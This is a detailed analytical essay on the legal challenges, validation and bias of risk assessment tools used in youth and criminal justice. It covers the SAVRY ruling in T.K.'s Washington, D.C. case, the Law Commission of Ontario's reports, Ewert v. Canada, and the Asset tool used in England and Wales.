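Two accounts describe the ruling. *Junk Science at Sentencing* (Sinha, 2021) cites the judge's order and the defence's motion page by page. Maneka Sinha, a law professor at the University of Maryland, credits the litigation with inspiring her article and sides firmly with the defence. The other account, the AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), reports on a workshop at which a lawyer from the city's Public Defender Service spoke. It names neither the boy nor the tool, but it almost certainly describes the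 same case. The court and the year match, and Rachel Cicurel, whose litigation Sinha credits, was a public defender in the city, according to Lyon's *To Compute, or Not to Compute*.

### The day before the hearing

T.K. had pleaded guilty to a felony. He was about to finish high school, several colleges had admitted him, and he had a close family. The prosecutor and the probation agency both thought he should go home on probation, so only its length was undecided.

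The day before the hearing, the parties received the results of a routine court-ordered psychological evaluation. The evaluator had used the SAVRY and rated T.K. at high risk of future violence. The prosecutor and the probation agency then withdrew their recommendations and asked the judge to commit him to the city's Department of Youth Rehabilitation Services (DYRS). DYRS alone decides where a committed youth lives, and T.K. could have spent years in a locked facility.

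The AI Now Institute explains that young people often plead guilty to violent offences on the understanding that they can get probation if they meet certain conditions, which may include a risk assessment. A late rating is so damaging because a high one can take away the chance of probation after the young person has given up a trial to get it.

The SAVRY is a structured professional judgement tool, although Lyon calls it an "AI program" and the AI Now Institute treats it as an algorithm. An evaluator rates each of 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high, for 0, 1 or 2 points, but the total does not determine the overall rating.

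According to Sinha, the evaluator in T.K.'s case made several mistakes. She entered the same behaviour under more than one factor, as if a single school fight were scored as both violence and impulsivity. She also miscounted the factors she had rated as elevated. The defence argued that her ratings supported an overall rating of "low", or "moderate" at most. With an actuarial instrument, anyone could have redone the sum and looked up the correct risk level. Here the judge had to decide whether the evaluator's reasoning supported a rating of "high".

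### The Daubert test

For much of the twentieth century, American courts admitted a scientific technique if specialists in its field generally accepted it. This rule came from *Frye v. United States* (1923) and allowed judges to avoid asking whether the technique worked. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, adopted in 1975, at first required only that the expert be qualified and the evidence helpful. New forensic methods, such as bitemark comparison, and lawsuits over toxic substances then brought much doubtful science into court. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to assess the reliability of scientific evidence themselves.

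The Court suggested five things for a judge to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has
- whether peer-reviewed journals have published work on it
- how often it gives wrong results
- whether there are standards for carrying it out
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

Rule 702 itself has included the test since 2000. The side offering the evidence must show that, more likely than not, the evidence rests on sufficient facts, the method is reliable, and the expert applied it reliably to the case.

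A method can be reliable in general and still fail the last requirement. Sinha gives the example of a laboratory that has validated its DNA procedure for mixtures from up to three people. If a prosecutor offers a result from a five-person mixture, the science of DNA analysis may be sound, but the laboratory has not shown that its procedure works on that sample.

The AI Now Institute reports that the District of Columbia's court system had used the tool since 2004 and that nobody had challenged it before 2018. One reason may be that the District adopted Rule 702 only in 2016. Its earlier test was general acceptance, which a well-known instrument passes fairly easily.

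### What the judge decided

T.K.'s lawyers called an expert in psychology and risk assessment, and argued that the SAVRY does not reliably predict violence and that, even if it does, this evaluator had not used it reliably.

The judge pointed out that Rule 702 does not apply at sentencing or at a juvenile disposition hearing, so he could have given the report whatever weight he liked. Instead he held a hearing on its reliability and issued an order on 15 March 2018. As Sinha recounts it, the judge found that the evaluator's data did not support her conclusion, and he did not rely on the assessment. Sinha implies that T.K. kept his liberty.

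The AI Now Institute instead reports a ruling that the tool "had not been sufficiently validated to be admissible". That would be a finding about the instrument, whereas Sinha describes a finding about one evaluator's use of it. The judge may have criticised both. Sinha's version deserves more weight because she cites the order, while the institute was summarising a talk. "Admissible" is also slightly misleading, since no rule of admissibility applied at that stage.

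If Sinha is right, the ruling was much narrower than the workshop report suggests, because a judge who found that the evaluator had double-counted and miscounted would not need to decide whether the SAVRY works.

### Two studies, or many?

The most striking claim in the AI Now Institute's account concerns the evidence for the tool. The defence lawyers reportedly found only two studies of it. One was 20 years old and the other was an unpublished master's thesis that nobody had reviewed. (In Lyon's retelling, these have merged into a thesis by a 20-year-old student.)

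This count cannot include all the research on the SAVRY. The first version of its manual dates from 2002, so a study from about 1998 could not have tested the finished tool. By 2018 there was a good deal of published work. Sinha cites a 2012 article on how consistently probation officers score the tool. *Estimation of Risk Using the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth*, published by Childs, Frick and colleagues in 2014, compared the tool's professional judgements with a statistical grouping of its ratings, using 177 youths whom staff had assessed before probation. The guidebook by Vincent and colleagues had named the SAVRY as one of the two best-researched juvenile tools, and researchers have tested a tool of this type in Catalonia. The two studies may have been the only ones on Washington's youths or the court's own procedure, but the workshop report does not make this clear.

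The SAVRY would probably do fairly well in general on the five *Daubert* factors. Researchers can test it and have published their results, it has a manual, and many specialists accept it. Its weak point is the error rate, because two evaluators may use different thresholds for a "high" rating, so a rate measured with one group of evaluators may not hold for another.

The judge could not have learned from that general record how often youths in Washington whom local evaluators rated high-risk went on to commit violence. T.K.'s case is also a good argument against the guidebook's exemption of such tools from local validation. Their results depend on the evaluator, so studies of careful raters elsewhere are little help if local evaluators count the same fight twice.

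Sinha also notes that developers have warned against using risk tools to decide punishment, because they designed the tools for planning treatment after sentencing. This objection is weaker in juvenile court, where a disposition is supposed to provide treatment anyway. But the prosecutor wanted T.K. confined because of the rating, and justifying that would require evidence that enough youths like him become violent if they go home. Such evidence is hard to produce because violence is much rarer than reoffending in general, as Washington State found when it validated its court assessment.

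### Why such challenges are rare

Courts see these tools often. Urquhart and Viljoen (2014), in *The SAVRY and YLS/CMI in Adolescent Court Proceedings*, reviewed 50 cases from Canada, the United States and elsewhere that involved one of the two instruments, mostly at sentencing or in decisions about transfer to adult court. In the United States, defendants have the least power to object to bad science in these proceedings.

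The low standard comes from *Williams v. New York* (1949). A jury had recommended sparing Samuel Williams's life, but the trial judge sentenced him to death, relying partly on a probation report that contained untested psychological claims. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that judges need broad information about the person before them. Williams left prison after 16 years, when his conviction was overturned, and later received $120,000 for malicious prosecution and false arrest. Later courts have read the decision to mean that information at sentencing need only be "minimally reliable". The stricter rule protects defendants at trial, but more than 95% of American criminal defendants now plead guilty, so most never have one.

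Such challenges also face practical obstacles. Defence lawyers at the workshop said that most of their colleagues lack the time or expertise to bring one. Sinha thinks T.K. succeeded because he had well-resourced lawyers who were willing to bring a claim that the law did not support, and a judge who was willing to hear it. The evaluator's mistakes were also visible on the page, which must have helped, because a rating that was too high despite correct addition would have been much harder to challenge.

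T.K.'s lawyers could at least see the questions and the instructions for using them, which defendants often cannot do when the software is commercial. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis, an adult, partly on the basis of a high COMPAS score. He argued that he could not contest a formula he was not allowed to see, but the state's Supreme Court refused his request to examine it, as Sawyer (2018) recounts in *Breaking open the “black box”*. A writer in The New York Review of Books describes *State v. Loomis* (2016) as perhaps the leading case on risk scores at sentencing.

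Sinha wants courts to apply Rule 702 at sentencing to scientific evidence that supports a harsher punishment, but not to evidence the defendant offers in mitigation. She argues that a mistake against the defendant can take away years of liberty, while a mistake in the defendant's favour does the government much less harm. Under her proposal, a youth could use a low SAVRY rating even if the prosecutor could not use a high one. This makes little sense scientifically, since the same studies support both ratings. Arizona, Arkansas and Nebraska already apply their rules of evidence in this one-sided way at death penalty hearings.

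Her proposal would give agencies a strong reason to validate their tools, because the side relying on a high rating would have to show that the method was reliable. It might achieve less in practice, because courts have generally read Rule 702 as favouring admission, as a federal court in Washington noted in *Garcia Ramirez et al v. U.S. Immigration and Custom Enforcement et al*. Sinha concedes that judges often admit weak forensic evidence, particularly when prosecutors offer it. A hearing also cannot replace a validation study, because a judge can find out whether a study exists and whether the evaluator followed the manual, but cannot track several hundred local youths for a year to see who reoffends.

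### How far the ruling reaches

The order in T.K.'s case did not ban the SAVRY or oblige any other judge to hold a hearing on it. A trial judge's order decides one case, and other judges, even in the same courthouse, may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. Every trial judge in the city does have to follow the rulings of the District's Court of Appeals, including *In re K.G.*, which concerned the detention of juveniles and was decided a month before the order in T.K.'s case (DC Courts, 2018).

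Three years later, Sinha still called the case "only a single data point" and doubted that its circumstances would recur. Prosecutors do not seem to have lost confidence in risk tools. Jerstad (2024) tells them in *What Juvenile Court Prosecutors Need to Know about Risk Assessment Instruments* that these tools can make decisions more informed and objective.

Washington's agencies have since reviewed some of their other tools. In a presentation, DYRS (2020) considered replacing its own risk tool with the YLS/CMI or the Modified PACT. The D.C. Superior Court's *Special Order for Access to Juvenile Records by Evident Charge* gave a contractor access to case files to validate the form used at intake. The 2018 order helped one youth, but a validation of this kind could affect every youth who goes through intake.

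### Youth as risk and as mitigation

Even if a tool passes all these tests, a judge still has to decide what to do with a score that is high partly because the defendant is young. Youth raises the score because young people offend more than older ones, but courts also treat young people as less to blame. The law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin call youth a "double-edged sword" in a 2018 paper that Sawyer summarises.

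They studied tools for adults. Using seven factors, they partly reconstructed the COMPAS score for violent reoffending and found that age accounted for about 60% of it. On average, 18-year-old defendants scored twice as high as 40-year-olds. In all seven of the other tools they examined, being 18 instead of 50 raised the score at least as much as a substantial criminal record did. In the Public Safety Assessment, being under 23 adds as much to the risk score as three or more convictions for violence.

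A judge who sees only the words "high risk" may take them as a description of the defendant's character. Stevenson and Slobogin argue that judges "might unknowingly and unintentionally use youth as a blame-aggravator", when they would otherwise have treated it as a reason for leniency. They cite a survey of Virginia judges in which only 29% were very familiar with the risk tool they used.

Juvenile tools score only young people, and many count the age at which a youth first got into trouble. A reassessment scale proposed by DYRS (2017) adds two points if a youth's first finding followed an arrest at 13 or younger, and none if the arrest came at 16 or older. A boy arrested at 12 therefore gets the most points for what he did when he was least mature. The SAVRY's factors include impulsivity and delinquent friends, both common in adolescence. Yet according to the DC Courts opinion in *K.G.*,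 "cognitive and emotional immaturity" is the reason the District does not treat children like adults.

The usual reply is that risk and blame are separate questions, and a judge can consider them one at a time. For example, the risk rating might determine how often an officer visits, while the youth's immaturity limits the severity of the disposition. Sawyer thinks judges could do this if they had training and knew what went into the score. Stevenson and Slobogin are less confident, because a judge who has read "high risk" may find it hard to ignore the label when considering blame.

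Risk and blame are easiest to keep apart when the court has two decisions to make. In T.K.'s case the court had only one, whether to commit him, and it had to reflect both. No validation study can show how a judge should weigh one against the other. An evaluator can make the conflict easier to see by stating which factors produced the rating, so that the judge knows when a "high risk" rating is largely due to the person's youth.

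## Ontario's lessons from the American experience

Most of the American agencies began using their scores before they learned how well the scores worked. The Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, tried to learn from the American experience before Canadian courts widely adopted such tools. In October 2020 it published *The Rise and Fall of AI and Algorithms in American Criminal Justice* so that policymakers could settle the main legal and practical questions first.

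The commission's evidence comes almost entirely from adult courts. Its case study was pretrial tools that estimate whether a defendant on bail will miss court or commit another crime, which it thought were probably the most widely used algorithmic tools in criminal proceedings anywhere. It gave less attention to sentencing and parole. Juvenile instruments do not appear among its ten lessons, and two of the best-known cases it used, the COMPAS scores of Broward County, Florida, and the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, involved adults. Its points about bias and secrecy apply equally to a youth's score, unlike most of its points about release conditions.

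### Why American support rose and fell

Nye Thomas, the commission's executive director, told *Canadian Lawyer* that supporters wanted the tools to reduce racial bias by making judges' decisions less subjective, and had not promoted them as a way to get tough on crime or save money. Many also hoped to replace cash bail, under which defendants who cannot pay stay in jail. New Jersey adopted a tool in 2014, partly at the urging of the Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit in Baltimore. *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't* (Simonite, 2020) recounts how the institute's advocacy helped the tools spread to most states.

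The opposition came largely from people who also disliked cash bail. Law360's *Bail Reform's Surge Puts New Spin On Old Fears Of Bias* describes a statement of concern signed by more than 100 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute stopped supporting pretrial risk assessment tools. According to The Appeal's *Criminal justice group drops support for pretrial risk assessment tools*, it now held that the data behind all such tools reflected structural racism, "regardless of their science, brand, or age".

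The "fall" in the commission's title therefore refers to a loss of support among reformers. Courts kept using the tools, and the commission itself said their use had expanded rapidly. The institute changed its mind because it objected to the data behind all of the tools, not because one had failed a validation. No validation result could have answered that objection.

### Data, bias and policy

The commission called its first lesson "bias in, bias out". Pretrial tools draw on arrests, convictions, education and employment, all of which reflect racially unequal treatment, and the commission concluded that the scores are "inevitably biased". Leaving race off the form does not solve the problem, because a criminal record can partly stand in for race.

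In a prominent example, a 2016 ProPublica study compared COMPAS scores in Broward County with reoffending over two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The commission repeated ProPublica's description of the scores as "remarkably unreliable", but ProPublica was referring to predictions of violent crime. Only 20% of the people flagged for violence went on to commit any. That percentage depends as much on how rare violence is as on the tool, as the Gluecks' table showed in the Bronx. Among all defendants with medium or high scores, roughly 60% of both Black and white defendants reoffended. The scores were therefore unfair by one measure and about equal by another, and the same conflict arose with Oregon's juvenile form. The commission's second lesson concerned the choice between such measures.

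The claim that risk instruments are "inevitably biased" is probably right as a warning but too sweeping as a finding, because the amount of bias depends on the items an instrument uses and the outcome it predicts. Arrests for minor drug offences depend heavily on where police patrol, while court findings for serious violence depend on it less. An agency can at least check whether its results hold under more than one definition of reoffending.

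Several other lessons concern what happens after scoring. *Artificial Intelligence and Law Reform* (2021), a column on the Canadian legal website Slaw, quotes the commission's view that setting low, medium and high levels is "an explicit policy choice, not a statistical or technical outcome". The commission also separated the prediction from the "release matrix", the grid that turns a score into a recommendation. American detention forms often mixed the two. Santa Clara County's points for selling drugs, for example, had more to do with how to treat drug dealing than with prediction.

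### Disclosure, litigation and public participation

Silver and Christian (2020), in *Harnessing the Power of AI Technology*, list three things that the commission thought a defendant might be unable to see: the data behind a tool, the weight given to each factor, and whether some factors stand in for race or poverty. The software company in Loomis's case kept its formula secret. Silver and Christian think a Canadian defendant would do better, because they read the Supreme Court of Canada's 2005 decision in *May v. Ferndale Institution* as confirming a right to see proprietary software information relevant to a constitutional claim.

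That reading is generous, because the court did not have to weigh a company's trade secrets against a prisoner's rights. The federal prison service owned the computerised scale it had used when it moved inmates to higher security, and it refused to give them the scoring matrix. The court held that the service had broken its statutory duty to disclose the information behind its decision. Silver and Christian's practical advice is still sound. They want governments to build their own tools, use open-source software or buy only from companies that will disclose how a tool works.

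The commission did not expect lawsuits to substitute for regulation. A case can correct one person's score, as T.K.'s did in Washington, D.C., but it does not fix the statistical problems behind that score. According to Slaw, people who benefit from a flawed score also have no reason to challenge it.

The commission also wanted the communities most affected to help design any tool, along with lawmakers and technologists. In Law Times' *AI use in U.S. criminal justice reinforced racialized decision-making*, Thomas argued against leaving the design to a few developers working in private. In American juvenile justice, the tools were usually designed by judges, lawyers and probation staff. Wider participation would help with questions of fairness, such as whether to count a youth's neighbourhood, which Washington State's administrators decided among themselves. But it cannot establish that the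 items are predictive, as Rhode Island found with its consensus scale.

The commission warned against adopting "unproven and under-evaluated technologies" too quickly and concluded that using them in Canadian courts at that point would be a mistake. It did not want to rule them out permanently. It raised a moratorium as a question for discussion and expected the use of AI in criminal justice to grow. Its ten lessons are issues to resolve and do not include a test that a tool can pass or fail. An official who accepted all of them would still need to decide how many cases to follow, for how long, and how large a gap between risk levels was good enough.

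### Whether to use scores at all

Law professors Silver and Christian praised the report but thought the commission had moved too quickly to best practices, without first asking the basic question of why the justice system needed these tools. Transparency lets a person find out how a court reached a decision, but it "does not protect people from the imposition of those decisions". They also argued that scores conflict with recent Supreme Court rulings that require a judge to fit bail to the individual. They doubted that training would fix much, because judicial independence makes it hard to force judges to learn how scores work.

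The answer to Silver and Christian's question depends on what judges do without a score. They note that Black and Indigenous people are over-represented in Canada's justice system. Since Canadian courts made little use of risk instruments, most of that disparity must have arisen from decisions by people. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an American report on pretrial reform, concludes that courts without these instruments often assess risk less accurately and fail to reduce unnecessary detention. It also acknowledges that a tool free of bias can still contribute to racial disparities. The report received funding from Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the Public Safety Assessment, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

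The juvenile evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. Among the six probation offices that adopted a tool and wrote rules for it, placements became less likely where they had been common and more likely where they had been rare. This suggests that a structured tool can improve decisions, but it seems to do so where existing decisions were poor and the agency also changed its rules. Slaw sensibly advises treating a score as a measurement and never as the decision, but tools still need testing because a judge with the final say can rely on a bad measurement.

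### What the 2025 paper adds

In April 2025 the commission returned to the subject with *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism* (D'Andrea and Christian, 2025), one of five papers it published for consultation. Armando D'Andrea is a lawyer at Legal Aid Ontario, and Gideon Christian is the professor who had criticised the 2020 report. The paper moves from American experience to Canadian law and extends the discussion from bail to sentencing, prison and parole.

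D'Andrea and Christian report that Canadian criminal courts were not yet using AI-enabled risk tools. They expect such tools to arrive, perhaps indirectly through services for children, families or people with addictions. Assessments from these services can end up before a judge, who would then have to interpret a tool that the court had not chosen.

Much of the paper concerns how a court would handle a score as evidence. If a score counts as expert opinion, the defence would normally cross-examine the expert, but it cannot cross-examine software. Few specialists could testify in the software's place, and it is unclear who would pay them. Developers also change their software, so a validation of one version may not cover the next. American agencies had this problem with instruments that used no AI, each time they changed a cut-off or an item.

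A right to disclosure is less useful at bail hearings, where defence lawyers often argue for release with only a short summary of the allegations. A lawyer who wants to know how the software reached "high risk" may have to ask for an adjournment, which keeps the client in jail for extra days. Otherwise, the hearing goes ahead with an unexplained score in front of the judge.

The paper also argues that risk scores conflict with the law on Indigenous and Black defendants. The Criminal Code tells courts to pay particular attention at bail to the circumstances of Indigenous people and of vulnerable groups that are over-represented in custody. In *Ipeelee* (2012) and *Morris* (2021), appeal courts told sentencing judges to consider how colonialism and anti-Black racism had shaped an offender's life. Unemployment or a disrupted education might therefore raise a person's risk score but count in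 his favour in the judge's reasoning.

The paper presents its safeguards as nineteen questions for consultation, and does not firmly recommend all of them. One question is whether prosecutors who rely on a score should have to prove that the tool is reliable and valid, and whether defendants who offer a low score in mitigation should have to do the same. Sinha would apply this requirement only to the prosecution. Other questions concern disclosure rules for companies and changes to variables that carry racial discrimination into the score. The last is what laws should ensure "rigorous testing and validation of these tools for bias before their deployment", and how to monitor the tools afterwards. The paper goes further than the 2020 report by treating testing before use as a possible legal requirement and considering who should have to prove that a tool is reliable and valid.

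The weakest part of D'Andrea and Christian's account is the history, which describes the first three generations of risk assessment as human judgement and the fourth as algorithmic. Burgess's points table of 1928 was already a formula, and many fourth-generation forms are questionnaires that an officer fills in by hand. Their distinction draws attention to software that Canada does not yet use and away from the scores it has used for decades.

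### What Ontario had enacted by late 2026

The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), the project's final report, came out on 22 October. CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026) says the commission heard from more than 1,400 people.

The Law Commission of Ontario's 29 recommendations include a provincial law on AI in criminal justice, a public register of AI systems, standard risk assessments and a dedicated supervisory body, according to its summary. The register would address an old complaint about disclosure. Silver and Christian recalled that Canadians had learned from the press, not the police, that several forces were using Clearview AI's facial recognition software. *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) adds that the commission wants mandatory impact assessments, continuous auditing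 and evaluation, more money for legal aid, and a federal and provincial committee to develop rules for AI evidence. The proposed law would start from a precautionary principle.

These were still proposals. Ontario had passed a general law for the public sector, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024, which lets the government regulate how public bodies disclose their use of AI and manage its risks. The commission wants the province to amend that act or add a companion law. Ryan Fritsch and Nye Thomas write in the final report's executive summary, which So quotes, that no Canadian government had yet enacted laws or regulations on the use of AI by police or criminal courts. Six years after the first report, Ontario therefore had no legal requirement to test a risk tool before a criminal court relied on it.

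Even the proposed law might not cover most youth risk scores. The 2024 act defines AI as a machine-based system that infers predictions or other outputs from the information it receives. A questionnaire that a probation officer adds up by hand does not fit that definition, although it fits the broad meaning of "algorithm" in the 2020 report. Whether a new law covered such questionnaires would depend on how it defined an AI system.

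### Ewert v. Canada

Canada already had one legal duty to check a risk tool, which came from a case about conventional prison assessments. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man, had spent more than 30 years in federal custody and was serving two life sentences, for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada assessed him with five instruments, one that measured psychopathic traits and four that estimated the risk of violent or sexual offending. The results could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole. Ewert argued that researchers had developed and tested the instruments mainly on non-Indigenous people, and that nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

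The case depended on section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". A Federal Court judge ruled for Ewert in 2015, but an appeal court reversed the decision. In June 2018 the Supreme Court ruled by seven to two that the duty covers the results of risk instruments and that the service had breached it. The service had known of the concern since 2000 and had kept using the instruments without research to resolve it.

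The evidence showed a risk of cultural bias, but nobody had measured its size, and the court did not find that the instruments were inaccurate for Indigenous people. Without that measurement, Ewert could not show that the instruments overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, so he lost his constitutional claims. The majority held that to keep using the instruments, the service had to find out whether they worked differently for Indigenous people, and change or drop them if the results required it. The two dissenting judges thought section 24(1) was only about keeping accurate records.

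This makes it a legal duty to validate tools locally for a group within the population, but the duty has limits. The court required research on tools already in use and did not order the service to stop using them in the meantime. The ruling came eighteen years after concerns were first raised. D'Andrea and Christian use the section to question group-based predictions at sentencing, but it binds only the federal prison service, not sentencing judges or provincial youth probation.

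### The youth inventory in Canada

Canada has used juvenile risk scores longest in youth probation. Robert Hoge and Don Andrews, psychologists at Carleton University in Ottawa, adapted the YLS/CMI from an adult inventory that Andrews had developed with Ontario's probation service. By the 1990s, well before the commission looked for lessons in the United States, Ontario was assessing young offenders with an early version called the Ministry Risk/Need Assessment Form.

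In *Risk and Need Assessment of Juvenile Offenders* (1999), Sandy Jung and Edward Rawana tested the form in Ontario by following more than 250 young people for six months after their dispositions ended. Those who reoffended had scored higher in all eight areas of the form, which include family, school, friends and attitudes. The total score predicted reoffending for both sexes and for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous youths. Mark Olver, Keira Stockdale and Stephen Wong (2012) followed a smaller group of serious young offenders into adulthood and again found that the inventory predicted reoffending, including among Indigenous youths.

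This family of youth inventories has also predicted reoffending fairly well in wider research. A 2009 review by Olver, Stockdale and Stephen Wormith found an average correlation of about 0.3 between scores and later offending. If half the youths reoffend, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67, well above the 0.55 in Nebraska's probation office. A later review by the same three researchers, covering adult and youth versions, found that the scales predicted better in Canada than in the United States. Canadian staff may have been better trained, Canadian records may include more of the later offences, or the items may suit Canada better because they were chosen there. Whatever the reason, Nebraska could not have relied on the Canadian results. Wormith co-authored the adult inventory, so independent confirmation would be useful.

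The evidence on how well the tool works for Indigenous youth is encouraging but limited. A study with only 100 Indigenous youths could find no significant difference from other youths even if the tool worked much worse for them. A province that scored 100 Indigenous youths a year would need many years of cases to get a clear answer.

Even if an instrument ranks Indigenous and other youths similarly well, a risk level may not mean the same thing for both groups. Holly Wilson and Leticia Gutierrez (2014) reviewed studies of the adult inventory and found that it predicted reoffending among Indigenous offenders, though several of its parts did so less accurately than among non-Indigenous offenders. Indigenous offenders rated low-risk also reoffended more often than other low-risk offenders. Ewert had feared the opposite, but the pattern resembles the gap between Black and white youths in Virginia.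 It may reflect closer policing, a lack of local services or something the form leaves out. An agency would need to publish the reoffending rate at each level, separately for Indigenous and other youths, before a judge could know what "low" or "high" means for either group.

Canadian law limits the harm a high score can do to a young person. The Youth Criminal Justice Act requires judges to consider every reasonable alternative to custody, with particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous youths. It also forbids them to use custody as a substitute for child protection, mental health care or other social measures. Family trouble, poor schooling and drug use all add points on the inventory. Under the act, a judge may respond to them by arranging help, but may not lock a youth up in place of that help.

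## Tests of youth risk tools in England and Wales and in Catalonia

England and Wales introduced a single assessment called Asset nationally in April 2000 and began the main test of it that summer. Local teams therefore scored thousands of young people before anyone knew how well the scores predicted new offences. In Catalonia, researchers used old records to compare an established violence assessment with machine-learning models that no court was using.

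### Asset and its launch

The Crime and Disorder Act 1998 created the Youth Justice Board, which monitors the youth justice system. The act also led to local youth offending teams of police officers, social workers, probation officers, and health and education staff. The board wanted all these professions to assess young people in the same way. It hired researchers at Oxford University, who began work in the spring of 1999 and drew on a tool for adult offenders, according to *Professional discretion and Asset*.

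Baker, Jones and colleagues (2003) describe the resulting tool in *The Evaluation of the Validity and Reliability*. An assessor rates 12 areas of a young person's life from 0 to 4, for a total of up to 48. The areas are living arrangements, family and personal relationships, education or work, neighbourhood, lifestyle, substance use, physical health, emotional and mental health, perception of self and others, thinking and behaviour, attitudes to offending, and motivation to change. Unscored sections cover the young person's record, strengths, vulnerability and signs of possible serious harm. Young people can also fill in their own form, "What do YOU think?".

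Each rating is supposed to show how strongly an area is linked to further offending, not how serious the youth's problems are, so a boy with severe asthma would normally get no points for physical health. Staff found this distinction confusing and sometimes gave high ratings for problems unrelated to a youth's offending. The original total also left out static factors, so a long criminal record added nothing to it.

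The designers reviewed research on why young people offend, consulted a panel of practitioners and officials, and piloted the form. They had nine months to do this, because the board wanted Asset ready when the new teams started work. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this was too short to test Asset's validity and reliability fully. Even a 12-month follow-up would not have fitted. One in five practitioners who answered an early survey had received no training in Asset, and some experienced staff saw it as an insult to their skills.

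### How well the scores predicted

The board commissioned the validation from the Oxford centre that had designed the tool, which is a reason to check the results closely. The researchers collected 3,395 completed forms from 39 teams between June and September 2000 and checked police records for new convictions over the next 12 months. In *Further Development of Asset*, Baker, Jones and colleagues (2005) extended the follow-up to 24 months. The first column of results covers 1,081 youths and the second covers 2,233.

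| Asset score | New conviction within 12 months | New conviction within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 27% | 36% |
| 5–9 | 34% | 52% |
| 10–16 | 49% | 66% |
| 17–24 | 65% | 76% |
| 25–48 | 76% | 91% |

The AUC was 0.72 at 12 months and 0.73 at 24, well above the average of 0.64 for juvenile instruments in Schwalbe's review. This is a good result for an instrument whose designers had not fitted it to data. When the researchers treated an Asset score of 13 or more as a prediction of a new conviction, the predictions were correct for 67% of the youths at 12 months, compared with 51% if they had predicted a new conviction for everyone.

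Baker and colleagues reported that accuracy had risen to 69% at 24 months, but by then 65% of the youths had a new conviction. Asset's advantage over predicting a new conviction for everyone had therefore fallen from 16 percentage points to fewer than five. The AUC was steady, so the score still ranked young people about as well as before. Accuracy rose mainly because the reconviction rate had moved further from 50%.

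Asset did worse with youths who had received a final warning, a formal police warning given instead of prosecution. Of 923 such youths, 32% had a new conviction within 12 months. Asset's predictions were correct for 66% of them, slightly below the 68% achieved by predicting that no one would be reconvicted. Asset still separated lower-risk from higher-risk youths to some extent, since 18% of the lowest-scoring fifth had a new conviction, compared with 51% of the highest-scoring fifth.

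The researchers also tried adding the criminal record. Using only four facts (the type of offence, age at first reprimand, age at first conviction and number of previous convictions), they predicted correctly for 68% of youths, slightly more than with the 12 professional ratings together. They had set the points for these facts using the same youths, which slightly favours the facts in this comparison. Even so, the result resembles Georgia's, where two facts about a youth's record accounted for nearly all the predictive accuracy.

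The best version they validated, Revised Score 2, combined the four facts with the 12 ratings and gave more weight to the stronger predictors. Suppose an assessor gives the hypothetical 15-year-old from the American forms 3 points each for education and lifestyle, 2 each for family, substance use and thinking, and 0 for the rest. His original total is 12. Under Revised Score 2, those ratings are worth 14 points, and his earlier conviction and his age at the time add 10, for a total of 24 out of 64.

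In a second sample of 1,157 youths, Revised Score 2 was right for 70%, compared with 66% for the original, and its AUC was 0.75. The reconviction rate rose from 27% in the lowest fifth to 85% in the highest. The 2005 report gives it an AUC of 0.73 at 24 months, but this is inconsistent with the report's own score bands, which imply about 0.77.

Baker and colleagues concluded that Asset worked about as well for girls and ethnic minorities as for others, judging by the percentage of correct predictions. Their counts also allow a stricter check, of how many youths with no new conviction had scored 13 or more. The share was 34% both among ethnic minorities and in the whole sample. This is reassuring, but the minority group had only 194 members and combined Black, Asian and mixed-race youths, whose results may have differed. Among girls who scored 13 or more, 57% had a new conviction, compared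 with 67% of all youths who did. Asset therefore seems to have rated girls too high, as several American tools did.

### Different teams, different scores

The first study compared nine teams' Asset ratings with their youths' criminal histories. Four of the nine teams differed significantly from the rest. The youths in two of the teams had almost identical average scores for criminal history, 6.7 and 6.6, but their average Asset scores were 11.4 and 21.0. The second team's youths may have had more troubled lives, or its staff may have rated them more harshly. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

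For the 2005 report, the researchers filmed interviews with actors playing young offenders and asked staff across the country to score them. Only 60 practitioners, about 16% of those invited, returned their forms. One case was "Billy", a 13-year-old who stole presents for his mentally ill mother. The 43 people who scored him gave him 23 points on average, and 60% of their scores were within three points of the median. At least a quarter gave him 25 or more, which would have put him in the highest-scoring fifth of the national sample, but most of the others scored him below that group.

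Baker and colleagues called this level of consistency acceptable, which is fair if the form guides a conversation about Billy's problems but less satisfactory if a cut-off decides how often he must report. They also suspected that staff gave high ratings to girls with many welfare needs because of the needs themselves, whether or not these had led to offending.

The assessments did not always influence the intervention plans. The 150 plans examined from two teams often omitted problems that staff had rated as closely linked to offending, and they included standard targets for problems that staff had not rated that way.

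### The Scaled Approach

The score had much more influence from 30 November 2009, when a policy called the Scaled Approach took effect. A young person's assessed risk now placed him in one of three categories of intervention, which determined how intensively the team worked with him. *Youth Justice* (2009), the official guidance, covered what teams should propose to courts and how they should manage an order after sentence. The Youth Justice Board had consulted on the plan in 2007 and revised it twice before introducing it (Youth Justice Board, 2010).

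The board therefore had two large validation studies before it tied the intensity of intervention to the score, more than most of the American agencies had when they took a similar step. Both studies tested prediction, but neither tested whether young people offended less when the score set the amount of intervention. The 2005 report did not address this gap when it said that staff could trust Asset as an indicator of risk "and also therefore of the level and intensiveness of intervention required".

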